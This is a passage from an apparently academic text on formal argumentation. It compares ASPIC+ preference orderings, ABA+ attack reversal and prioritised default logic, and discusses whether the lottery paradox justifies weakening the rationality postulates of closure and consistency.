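
Dung also claimed that ASPIC+ with the elitist comparison can produce contradictory conclusions, even when the strict rules are closed under transposition. Credulous cumulativity then fails too, because no consistent theory can contain those conclusions as facts. Dung's claim appears to conflict with the ASPIC+ theorem.

The counterexample resembles the tandem example. Eva, Finn, Gus and Hana each presumably get a seat in a car, but the car has only three seats. For each person, there is a strict rule that if the other three have seats, that person has none. Eva's and Finn's claims are equally strong, and so are Gus's and Hana's, but neither Eva's nor Finn's claim is comparable with Gus's or Hana's.

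Dung uses the definition from the version of ASPIC+ then in print. There, a set of rules Γ is at most as strong as Γ′ if some rule in Γ is at most as strong as every rule in Γ′. Γ is strictly weaker if this holds in one direction but not in the other. Take the argument against Finn, which uses the claims of Eva, Gus and Hana:

- Eva's claim is at most as strong as Finn's, so the combined set is at most as strong as Finn's.
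- Finn's claim is not at most as strong as Gus's, so the converse fails.

The argument is therefore strictly weaker than its target, so its attack fails. The attacks from the other three arguments of this kind fail for the same reason. Since no argument is defeated, the system accepts both that all four people have seats and that none of them does.

The 2018 text by Modgil and Prakken instead defines "strictly weaker" directly, by requiring Γ to contain a rule strictly weaker than every rule in Γ′. No claim in the example is strictly weaker than another, so all four attacks succeed and produce four stable extensions, which each leave out one person. Anthony Young, Sanjay Modgil and Odinaldo Rodrigues gave this reply in *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* and recommended the strict definition, which Prakken had used in 2010.

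Dung's version violates the condition behind reasonable orderings, which requires that if a union of sets is weaker than Γ, at least one of the sets is weaker than Γ. The claims of Eva, Gus and Hana together are weaker than Finn's, but none of them is weaker by itself. The version of ASPIC+ that Dung criticised split this condition into two parts. One of the sets had to be at most as strong as Γ, and there had to be a set, possibly a different one, that Γ was not at most as strong as. Eva's claim satisfies the first part and Gus's satisfies the second, but no single claim satisfies both.

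Young and colleagues argue instead that the old comparison fails the second part, but their counterexample needs c ≤ a, a ≤ d and d ≤ b without c ≤ b, which no transitive ordering allows. One can show that the second part always holds for the old elitist comparison. Their remedy is still correct. The two definitions differ only when some rules are incomparable, so Dung's objection never affected total orderings.

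Dung's own proposal, the normal attack relation, compares individual defeasible rules instead of whole arguments. A rebuttal succeeds unless one of the attacker's last defeasible rules is strictly weaker than the rule that produced the conclusion under attack. Under restricted rebut, the target of a rebuttal always ends in a single defeasible rule, so when all premises are certain, the normal attack relation is equivalent to elitist last link with the corrected definition. Dung proves that the relation satisfies all five axioms if the strict rules are closed under transposition or contraposition, or satisfy the weaker self-contradiction axiom.

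With the corrected definitions, all four combinations guarantee consistency and closure under the conditions of the ASPIC+ theorem, but they differ as follows.

| Ordering | Accepted from the rules for a, b and ¬b | Cumulativity | Attack monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last link, elitist | a, b | yes | yes |
| Last link, democratic | a, b | yes | no |
| Weakest link, elitist | a, ¬b | no | yes |
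| Weakest link, democratic | a, b | yes | no |

Democratic weakest link satisfies cumulativity because, under this comparison, removing some of an argument's defeasible rules does not make it harder to defeat, as long as at least one remains. When a belief is confirmed, a rejected argument may no longer need the rules that supported that belief, but the arguments that defeated it before still defeat it.

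Elitist last link satisfies everything on Dung's list but still allows the information about Paul and Quinn to interfere with the weather forecast. Cumulativity does not apply to that case because it concerns only stable extensions, and there are none. Elitist weakest link protects the forecast under preferred semantics, at least without undercuts and with a total ordering, but it violates cumulativity in the dean example, where its conclusion changes. Both democratic orderings satisfy cumulativity but violate non-interference, because an irrelevant claim can strengthen an argument, as in the red sky example. None of these four orderings therefore satisfies both properties in general.

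### An ordering that reproduces prioritised default logic

One can also choose an ordering to match an existing logic. Gerhard Brewka's prioritised default logic starts from the facts and repeatedly applies the strongest applicable default whose consequent is new and does not contradict earlier conclusions. Researchers have used it to model agents whose beliefs, obligations and desires conflict. For instance, a research assistant who is obliged to teach but would rather not will teach if obligations outrank desires, and otherwise will not.

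Given the rules ⇒ a, a ⇒ b and ⇒ ¬b, this logic can start with either ⇒ a or ⇒ ¬b, because a ⇒ b requires a. It applies the stronger rule, ⇒ ¬b, and then ⇒ a. When a ⇒ b becomes applicable, ¬b blocks it. The result is a and ¬b, which already rules out every ordering in the table except elitist weakest link.

Young and colleagues use a case in which two conflicting arguments share a weak first step to show that elitist weakest link does not match prioritised default logic. Suppose a fact supports b by a rule of strength 1, and b supports c by a rule of strength 2 and ¬c by a rule of strength 3. Prioritised default logic yields ¬c. Under elitist weakest link, the shared rule is the weakest in both arguments, so neither argument is weaker than the other, and there are two stable extensions.

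An obvious repair is to ignore shared rules. That is still not enough, as five rules show:

- ⇒ c (1)
- d ⇒ e (2)
- ⇒ d (3)
- c ⇒ f (4)
- c ⇒ ¬(e ∧ f) (5)

Prioritised default logic accepts d, e, c and ¬(e ∧ f), and therefore rejects f. But if the comparison of arguments only ignores shared rules, the argument against f is too weak, because it uses the rule of strength 2, whereas the only unshared rule behind f has strength 4. The attacks on e and on ¬(e ∧ f) fail for similar reasons. Young and colleagues present the example as a mismatch with prioritised default logic, but the outcome is worse, because the system accepts the inconsistent set of e, f and ¬(e ∧ f).

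Their solution, the structure preference order, first ranks the rules again:

1. Among the rules whose antecedents follow from the facts, put the strongest at the top of the new ranking.
2. Add its consequent to what is available, and put the strongest of the remaining applicable rules next.
3. Continue until every rule has a place.

They then compare arguments by the new ranking and ignore shared rules. In the example with five rules, c ⇒ f falls from second place to last, so the attack on f succeeds. In the original example, a ⇒ b has strength 3 but falls from first place to last, because it can't be applied until a has been derived.

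Young and colleagues prove that, for a finite theory with totally ordered defaults, the resulting framework has exactly one stable extension, whose conclusions are those of prioritised default logic. Heyninck and Straßer note that this line of work establishes closure and both forms of consistency but does not mention non-interference. In the propositional case, non-interference seems to follow from the correspondence with prioritised default logic. Merging two theories that share no atoms does not change the first theory's strongest applicable default, and nothing in the second theory can block it. However, the logic violates cumulativity. If a becomes a fact, a ⇒ b applies first and the conclusion changes from ¬b to b.

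Dung adapts a stricter way of treating strength as an order of application from work by Delgrande, Schaub and Tompits and by Schaub and Wang. It requires a stronger rule to be applied before a weaker one, even if the stronger rule depends on the weaker rule's conclusion. Under this requirement, the rules for a, b and ¬b have no extension. Dung proves that any extension this approach produces is also stable under the normal attack relation.

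### Reversing attacks in ABA+

Under all these orderings, an attack fails when the attacker is too weak. ABA+, Čyras and Toni's version of assumption-based argumentation with preferences, reverses the attack instead. Its preferences are between assumptions, so the user doesn't have to rank whole arguments.

Suppose a set A derives the contrary of an assumption β. If no assumption used in the derivation is strictly weaker than β, A attacks β as usual. If at least one is strictly weaker, β attacks the set of assumptions used in the derivation.

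In the referendum example, suppose the user makes Ann's conclusion, "leave", the contrary of "bob" but forgets to declare a corresponding contrary for "ann". The only attack is then from "ann" on "bob". Zed trusts Bob more than Ann, because Ann likes to make big claims. If we cancelled the attack because of this preference, we could accept both assumptions, and would then conclude "leave" while also accepting "bob", which it contradicts. ABA+ instead reverses the attack, so "bob" attacks "ann" and the only complete extension is {bob}.

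Reversing attacks preserves every conflict, so a set of assumptions is conflict-free with preferences exactly when it is conflict-free without them. Čyras and Toni use this to derive closure and both forms of consistency under all the semantics they consider. Their results don't require contraposition, and they hold even when rules can derive assumptions. As in ABA without preferences, this consistency is relative to the contraries the user declares.

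Contraposition is not needed for these postulates, but some of it is needed to guarantee that extensions exist. Čyras and Toni's example has three assumptions, which we can read as trust in a rumour, in a diary and in an official record. The diary and the record are equally reliable, and the rumour is less reliable than either. There is one rule:

- rumour, diary → contrary(record)

The derivation uses the rumour, which is weaker than the record, so the record attacks the set {rumour, diary}. It does not attack either member separately, and nothing attacks the record. Every set therefore defends each of the three assumptions, and a complete extension would have to contain them all. But the three conflict, so no complete extension exists. This cannot happen in flat frameworks without preferences. The lack of a complete extension also violates crash resistance, since adding an unrelated framework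 about the weather would not create one.

The preferred extensions are {rumour, record} and {diary, record}. The first includes the rumour, the least reliable source, and leaves out the diary, one of the two most reliable, although the diary and the record do not conflict. This violates the principle of maximal elements, which requires every extension to contain all the strongest assumptions if the ordering is total and the set of those assumptions is closed and conflict-free.

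Weak contraposition is the missing condition. It applies only if a set A derives the contrary of β and contains an assumption weaker than β. Then, for at least one of the weakest such assumptions α, the rules must derive the contrary of α from β and the other members of A, or from some of these. Here that means adding one rule:

- record, diary → contrary(rumour)

Now the record and the diary together attack the rumour, and {diary, record} is the only complete extension. Full contraposition would also require a derivation against the diary. Čyras and Toni prove that weak contraposition restores the fundamental lemma in flat frameworks. Complete extensions then always exist, preferred extensions are complete, and there is exactly one grounded and one ideal extension. The principle of maximal elements also holds for preferred and ideal semantics. Without preferences, weak contraposition requires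 no extra rules. It does not give the same guarantees when rules can derive assumptions, because those frameworks can lack complete extensions even without preferences.

The rules for a, b and ¬b can also be written in ABA+, with an assumption for the applicability of each:

- x → a
- a, y → b
- z → ¬b

Let x, y and z have strengths 1, 3 and 2, and contraries ¬a, ¬b and b. ABA+ reverses the attack from z on y, so y attacks z. It also reverses the attack from {x, y} on z, so z attacks {x, y}. But {x, y} can defend itself because it contains y, and z does not attack y alone. The only complete extension is {x, y}, so ABA+ accepts a and b, as last link does. This framework does not satisfy weak contraposition, which would require, among other things, a derivation of ¬a from y and z. That derivation would contrapose the defeasible rule a ⇒ b, and there may be no reason to accept that inference.

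### Partial and unknown orderings

Only some of the results so far need a total ordering of the rules. The theorems on consistency and closure for ABA+ and, in corrected form, for ASPIC+ allow incomparable rules. ASPIC− needs a total ordering, as does the proof that preferred semantics satisfies non-interference when there are no undercuts. Heyninck and Straßer describe the extension to partial orderings as a challenge, and point to an earlier example in which incomparable priorities, rather than inconsistent information, caused a violation of crash resistance.

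Prioritised default logic handles a partial ordering by considering every total ordering that extends it. Each total ordering produces an extension, and a sceptical reasoner accepts only what all the extensions share. Suppose that a ⇒ b is stronger than ⇒ a, but ⇒ ¬b is comparable with neither. If ⇒ ¬b is ranked lowest, the logic applies the other two rules first and concludes a and b. If it is ranked in the middle or highest, the logic concludes a and ¬b. A sceptical reasoner therefore accepts only a. ASPIC+ gives the same answer without listing the total orderings, because neither of the arguments for b and ¬b is weaker, so they defeat each other. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) extends the argumentation account of this logic to partial orderings.

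Two rules may also have a definite order that we do not know. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (Yuste-Ginel, 2026) models one agent who is unsure how another ranks the arguments. The model divides the statements "X is at most as strong as Y" into certain and uncertain ones. A completion keeps all the certain statements and any selection of the uncertain ones, and each completion has its own graph of defeats.

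Suppose we do not know whether someone compares arguments by last link, compares them by weakest link, or considers B and C equally strong. We can then treat both "B is at most as strong as C" and "C is at most as strong as B" as uncertain. Keeping or dropping each statement gives four completions but only three different graphs. Either B defeats C, C defeats B, or they defeat each other, which happens if we keep both statements or neither. The grounded extension contains the argument for a in all three.

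A single graph in which each of the two defeats is uncertain can represent these three graphs only with the added constraint that at least one of the defeats occurs. Without that constraint, it would also allow a fourth graph, with no defeats, in which one could accept both b and ¬b. No preference ordering produces that graph here, since B and C cannot each be strictly weaker than the other. Yuste-Ginel uses a case of this form to show that graphs with independently uncertain defeats cannot represent uncertain preferences in general.

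Another type of constraint comes from subarguments. If ¬p defeats the premise p in some completions, it must defeat every argument built on p in exactly the same completions. Yuste-Ginel proves that neither type of constraint is enough by itself and conjectures that both together are.

Some uncertain graphs also cannot arise from uncertain preferences. The simplest has one argument that may or may not defeat itself. An argument cannot be strictly weaker than itself, so if it rebuts itself, the attack succeeds whatever the preferences.

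Yuste-Ginel does not study the rationality postulates and allows any ordering of arguments, so some completions can violate consistency. In the budget example with a defeasible reason to buy each of X, Y and Z, suppose we are unsure whether each combined argument is at most as strong as the purchase it attacks. In one completion all three comparisons hold, so all three attacks fail, as they did when reliabilities were multiplied. If the uncertainty were instead about the strengths of the rules, and each possible ranking were lifted to arguments by corrected weakest or last link, every completion would satisfy the conditions of the ASPIC+ theorem. Yuste-Ginel leaves uncertainty about rules to future work.

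## The lottery paradox and the case for giving up closure

Modgil and Prakken (2018) exclude some orderings that arise naturally from probabilities, such as the one computed by multiplying the reliabilities of purchases, which led the system to exceed the budget. One can instead keep the ordering and ask whether the postulates are too strong.

The best-known reason for thinking so is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg first presented in 1959. A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. We believe most things on weaker evidence than that, so it seems rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for every other ticket, yet we also know that one of them will win.

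These beliefs satisfy direct consistency, because none of them is the negation of another. They violate closure, because if tickets 2 to 1,000,000 all lose and some ticket wins, then ticket 1 wins, but nobody believes that ticket 1 will win. They also violate indirect consistency, because the strict rules lead to both "ticket 1 will win" and "ticket 1 will lose".

Kyburg concluded that the conjunction of two acceptable statements need not be acceptable. According to Makinson's *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (2012), Kyburg also considered the reply that we should believe only what is certain, but objected that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

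Makinson's paradox of the preface, from 1965, raises a similar problem without numerical probabilities. An author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some of them must be wrong. The author would be overconfident to withdraw the admission, and would have to cut most of the book to make an error unlikely.

Makinson treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule rather than giving it up altogether. The probability that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false. In the lottery, the two are equal, so the claim that k particular tickets will all lose is false with probability k/1,000,000. Someone who requires a probability of at least 0.99 can therefore combine up to 10,000 of these beliefs.

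### The lottery in standard ASPIC+

Let lᵢ mean that ticket i will lose. The theory contains a strict rule that exactly one ticket wins, a presumption ⇒ lᵢ for each ticket i, and all of classical logic. Let Lᵢ be the argument for lᵢ. The presumptions about all the other tickets, together with the rule that exactly one wins, give an argument Wᵢ that ticket i will win.

If the presumptions are equally strong, Wᵢ defeats Lᵢ for every ticket. Under restricted rebut, Lᵢ cannot defeat Wᵢ in return. The grounded extension therefore contains only the fact that one ticket wins and its logical consequences. Pollock endorsed this outcome for the lottery and called it collective defeat. In ASPIC+, the lottery also blocks an unrelated weather forecast under grounded semantics, as the disagreement about coffee did.

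Preferred semantics preserves the forecast and gives a million extensions, each with a different winner. The claim that ticket 7 will lose belongs to all but one of them, so a sceptical reasoner still rejects it. A credulous reasoner accepts both that ticket 7 will lose and that it will win. Both reasoners therefore treat the two claims alike, although the probability that ticket 7 will lose is 0.999999 and the probability that it will win is 0.000001.

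These results do not depend on the number of tickets. The tandem example works like a lottery with three tickets, where "John rides" corresponds to "ticket 1 loses" and any two such claims exclude the third. But a ticket in a three-ticket lottery has only a two-thirds chance of losing, and few people would believe that it will lose.

Unequal strengths can make matters worse. Makinson discusses an 1876 passage by John Venn that one can picture as a lottery in which one person holds two tickets and everyone else holds one. Suppose we rank the presumptions that each person will lose by their probabilities and use the elitist comparison. Any argument that someone with one ticket will win relies on the slightly weaker presumption that the person with two tickets will lose, so its attack fails. The argument that the person with two tickets will win uses only the stronger presumptions, so its attack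 succeeds. Grounded and preferred semantics both yield the conclusion that this person will win, although the probability is two in a million. The conclusions are consistent and closed. Venn thought it was a mistake to accept the most plausible of many alternatives regardless of its probability.

*Arguments and Their Strength* (Verheij) avoids collective defeat by measuring the strength of a reason as the conditional probability of its conclusion given that reason. The description of the lottery then strongly supports each claim that a particular ticket will lose, but gives no support to the conjunction of these claims, which contradicts the description. Verheij therefore rejects the rule that one may always conjoin supported conclusions.

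### Prakken's variant

In *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference* (2016), Prakken argued that requiring closure confuses truth with rational acceptability. A strict rule preserves truth, but a conclusion drawn from several uncertain claims inherits the risk of error in all of them, so it can be less acceptable than each claim alone. The same problem arises outside lotteries. For each part of a complex machine, we can accept that it will not fail, while knowing that some part eventually will.

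Prakken assumes that acceptance is all-or-nothing and that the system's formulas contain no probabilities. Pollock's alternative was to accept only that each ticket will very probably lose, which is compatible with a ticket winning. Prakken objects that we would then have to reword many ordinary defeasible rules in the same way, since "if p then usually q" often rests on a probability too.

The variant changes ASPIC+ in two steps:

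1. To accept every lᵢ, each Wᵢ must be too weak to defeat Lᵢ. Prakken therefore drops the requirement that at least one such attack must succeed, but keeps the other two requirements on reasonable orderings.
2. Wᵢ would now have no defeaters, so the system would accept both that ticket i will lose and that it will win. To prevent this, Prakken allows an attack on the conclusion of a strict rule if the rule combines at least two fallible arguments. Lᵢ can then defeat Wᵢ. Prakken calls this semi-restricted rebut.

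Conclusions drawn from only one fallible argument still cannot be attacked, because such attacks would bring back the preferred extensions in which John is both married and a bachelor.

Prakken's theorems state that every complete extension still satisfies direct consistency and subargument closure, along with two restricted postulates. They concern any selection of accepted arguments of which at most one is fallible:

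- Restricted closure: the extension accepts everything that strictly follows from the selection's conclusions.
- Restricted indirect consistency: the selection's conclusions stay consistent when strict rules are applied to them.

The theorems assume consistent axioms and strict rules closed under transposition or contraposition. Transposition is not enough, however, because a derivation can use the same fallible claim twice. Take these strict rules and their transpositions:

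- penguin → bird
- penguin → swims
- bird, swims → waterbird

We now add the presumptions "penguin" and "¬waterbird", and treat arguments with more presumptions as weaker. The last rule combines two fallible arguments, so "¬waterbird" can attack its conclusion, even though both arguments rest on "penguin". The grounded extension accepts "penguin", "bird" and "swims" but not "waterbird", which violates restricted closure. This cannot happen if the rules also include the direct step penguin → waterbird. Classical logic always provides such direct steps, so this problem does not arise in the lottery.

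To show how far conjunction can go, Prakken counts the presumptions in each argument and calls one argument weaker than another only if it uses over 600,000 more. The argument that k particular tickets will all lose uses k presumptions. The counterargument, that one of them will win, uses the other 1,000,000 − k. Prakken gives the results under preferred semantics:

| Tickets claimed to lose | Probability of the claim | Preferred extensions that accept it |
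|---|---|---|
| fewer than 200,000 | above 0.8 | all |
| 200,000 to 800,000 | 0.2 to 0.8 | some |
| more than 800,000 | below 0.2 | none |

For each ticket, every extension thus accepts that it will lose. Every extension also accepts that one ticket will win, but none accepts that all the tickets will lose. Grounded semantics accepts only the claims about fewer than 200,000 tickets. The figure of 600,000 is illustrative, and Prakken leaves open how to choose orderings in a principled way.

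*Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure* (Prakken, 2018) offers one answer for theories without undercuts. It defines an argument's strength as the probability that its premises and conclusions are all true. If all strengths come from a single probability distribution, two conflicting arguments cannot both have a strength above 0.5. An argument with a strength above 0.5 is therefore undefeated, so every complete extension contains it.

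Each Lᵢ easily qualifies, while Wᵢ has a strength of one in a million. (Treating the tickets as independent and multiplying their separate probabilities would give Wᵢ about 0.37.) But this system uses restricted rebut, so Lᵢ cannot defeat Wᵢ, and an extension can contain both. Prakken suggests accepting only arguments stronger than 0.5, which removes Wᵢ.

### Plans and predictions

Caminada defends the original postulates on practical grounds. If a system advises three people to ride a two-seat tandem, they cannot follow the advice. Nor can a buyer follow a purchasing plan that exceeds the budget. Caminada therefore expects a system to respect any constraint its user has stated as a strict rule.

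The objection applies to Prakken's variant. The argument against each rider combines two fallible arguments, those for the other two riders. Semi-restricted rebut therefore allows the same preferred extension as unrestricted rebut, with all three riders on the tandem, even if all the arguments are equally strong. Restricted closure permits this because deriving that Suzy is not on the tandem requires the arguments for both John and Mary.

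Caminada's case is convincing for plans, because people have to carry out the parts of a plan together, but predictions are different. Someone deciding whether to buy ticket 7 needs only the belief that ticket 7 will lose, and can act on it while also believing that some ticket will win. Suspending belief can even lead to worse decisions. In Makinson's example, a friend is spending far too much on lottery tickets, and someone who refuses to believe that the tickets will lose may say nothing and hope for a win.

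But predictions can also combine in a single decision. Suppose someone believes that ticket 7 will lose and promises its holder £500,000 if it wins. The promise has an expected cost of 50 pence. Making the same promise to every ticket holder costs £500,000 for certain. So Caminada's reply also covers beliefs when a decision relies on many of them at once. In Prakken's system, the person cannot simply combine a million accepted conclusions. They should check whether the conjunction "no ticket will win" is itself acceptable, and it is not.

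Makinson's criteria for tolerating inconsistency help distinguish the lottery from the tandem example. Tolerating an inconsistency is more reasonable when even the smallest inconsistent set of beliefs is large and removing the conflict would mean giving up a lot. In the lottery, the conflict arises only when all million predictions are combined, and removing it means suspending judgement on every ticket. In the tandem example, three claims are enough to produce a conflict, and one person can stay behind to resolve it.

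Researchers still disagree about whether the postulates are binding. DeLP's designers want closure only for conclusions that no argument can attack. Cramer and Friese require closure and define indirect consistency as closure together with direct consistency, so a system that gives up closure also fails indirect consistency.

### Which semantics benefit from weaker postulates

Restricted closure does not rescue every semantics that violates full closure. Each of the following outcomes omits a conclusion that strictly follows:

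| Accepted | Omitted | Fallible arguments needed | Restricted closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is married and a bachelor | John has a spouse | 1 | violated |
| The self-test is faulty | Its message is not good evidence | 1 | violated |
| Buy X and Y, having bought Z | Z has not been bought | 2 | satisfied |
| John, Mary and Suzy ride | Suzy does not ride | 2 | satisfied |
| Each ticket loses and one wins | Ticket 1 wins | 999,999 | satisfied |

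Prakken's weaker postulate therefore still counts against naive, stage, CF2 and weakly preferred semantics, which all fail it in the self-test example. The lottery paradox does not justify relaxing closure to discount self-defeating arguments, so anyone who wants to do that needs a different reason.

The choice among complete-based semantics now matters more than it did in standard ASPIC+. Prakken intends the ordering to determine when closure holds. This works for the tandem example under grounded semantics, which accepts none of the riders if all the arguments are equally strong. Under preferred semantics, there is still an extension with three riders when the arguments are equally strong. A sceptical reasoner avoids that conclusion because no rider belongs to every extension, but a planner who picks one extension may pick the one with three riders.

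Planners often need to choose who rides, since a cautious system that puts nobody on the tandem is of little use. For them, restricted rebut with a reasonable ordering is safer, because every preferred extension then respects the seating limit. For predictions, Prakken's variant with grounded semantics accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose, and does not pick a winner. A theory that contains both plans and predictions is harder to handle, because the variant applies the same definition of rebuttal to all strict rules, whether they describe a budget or a lottery.
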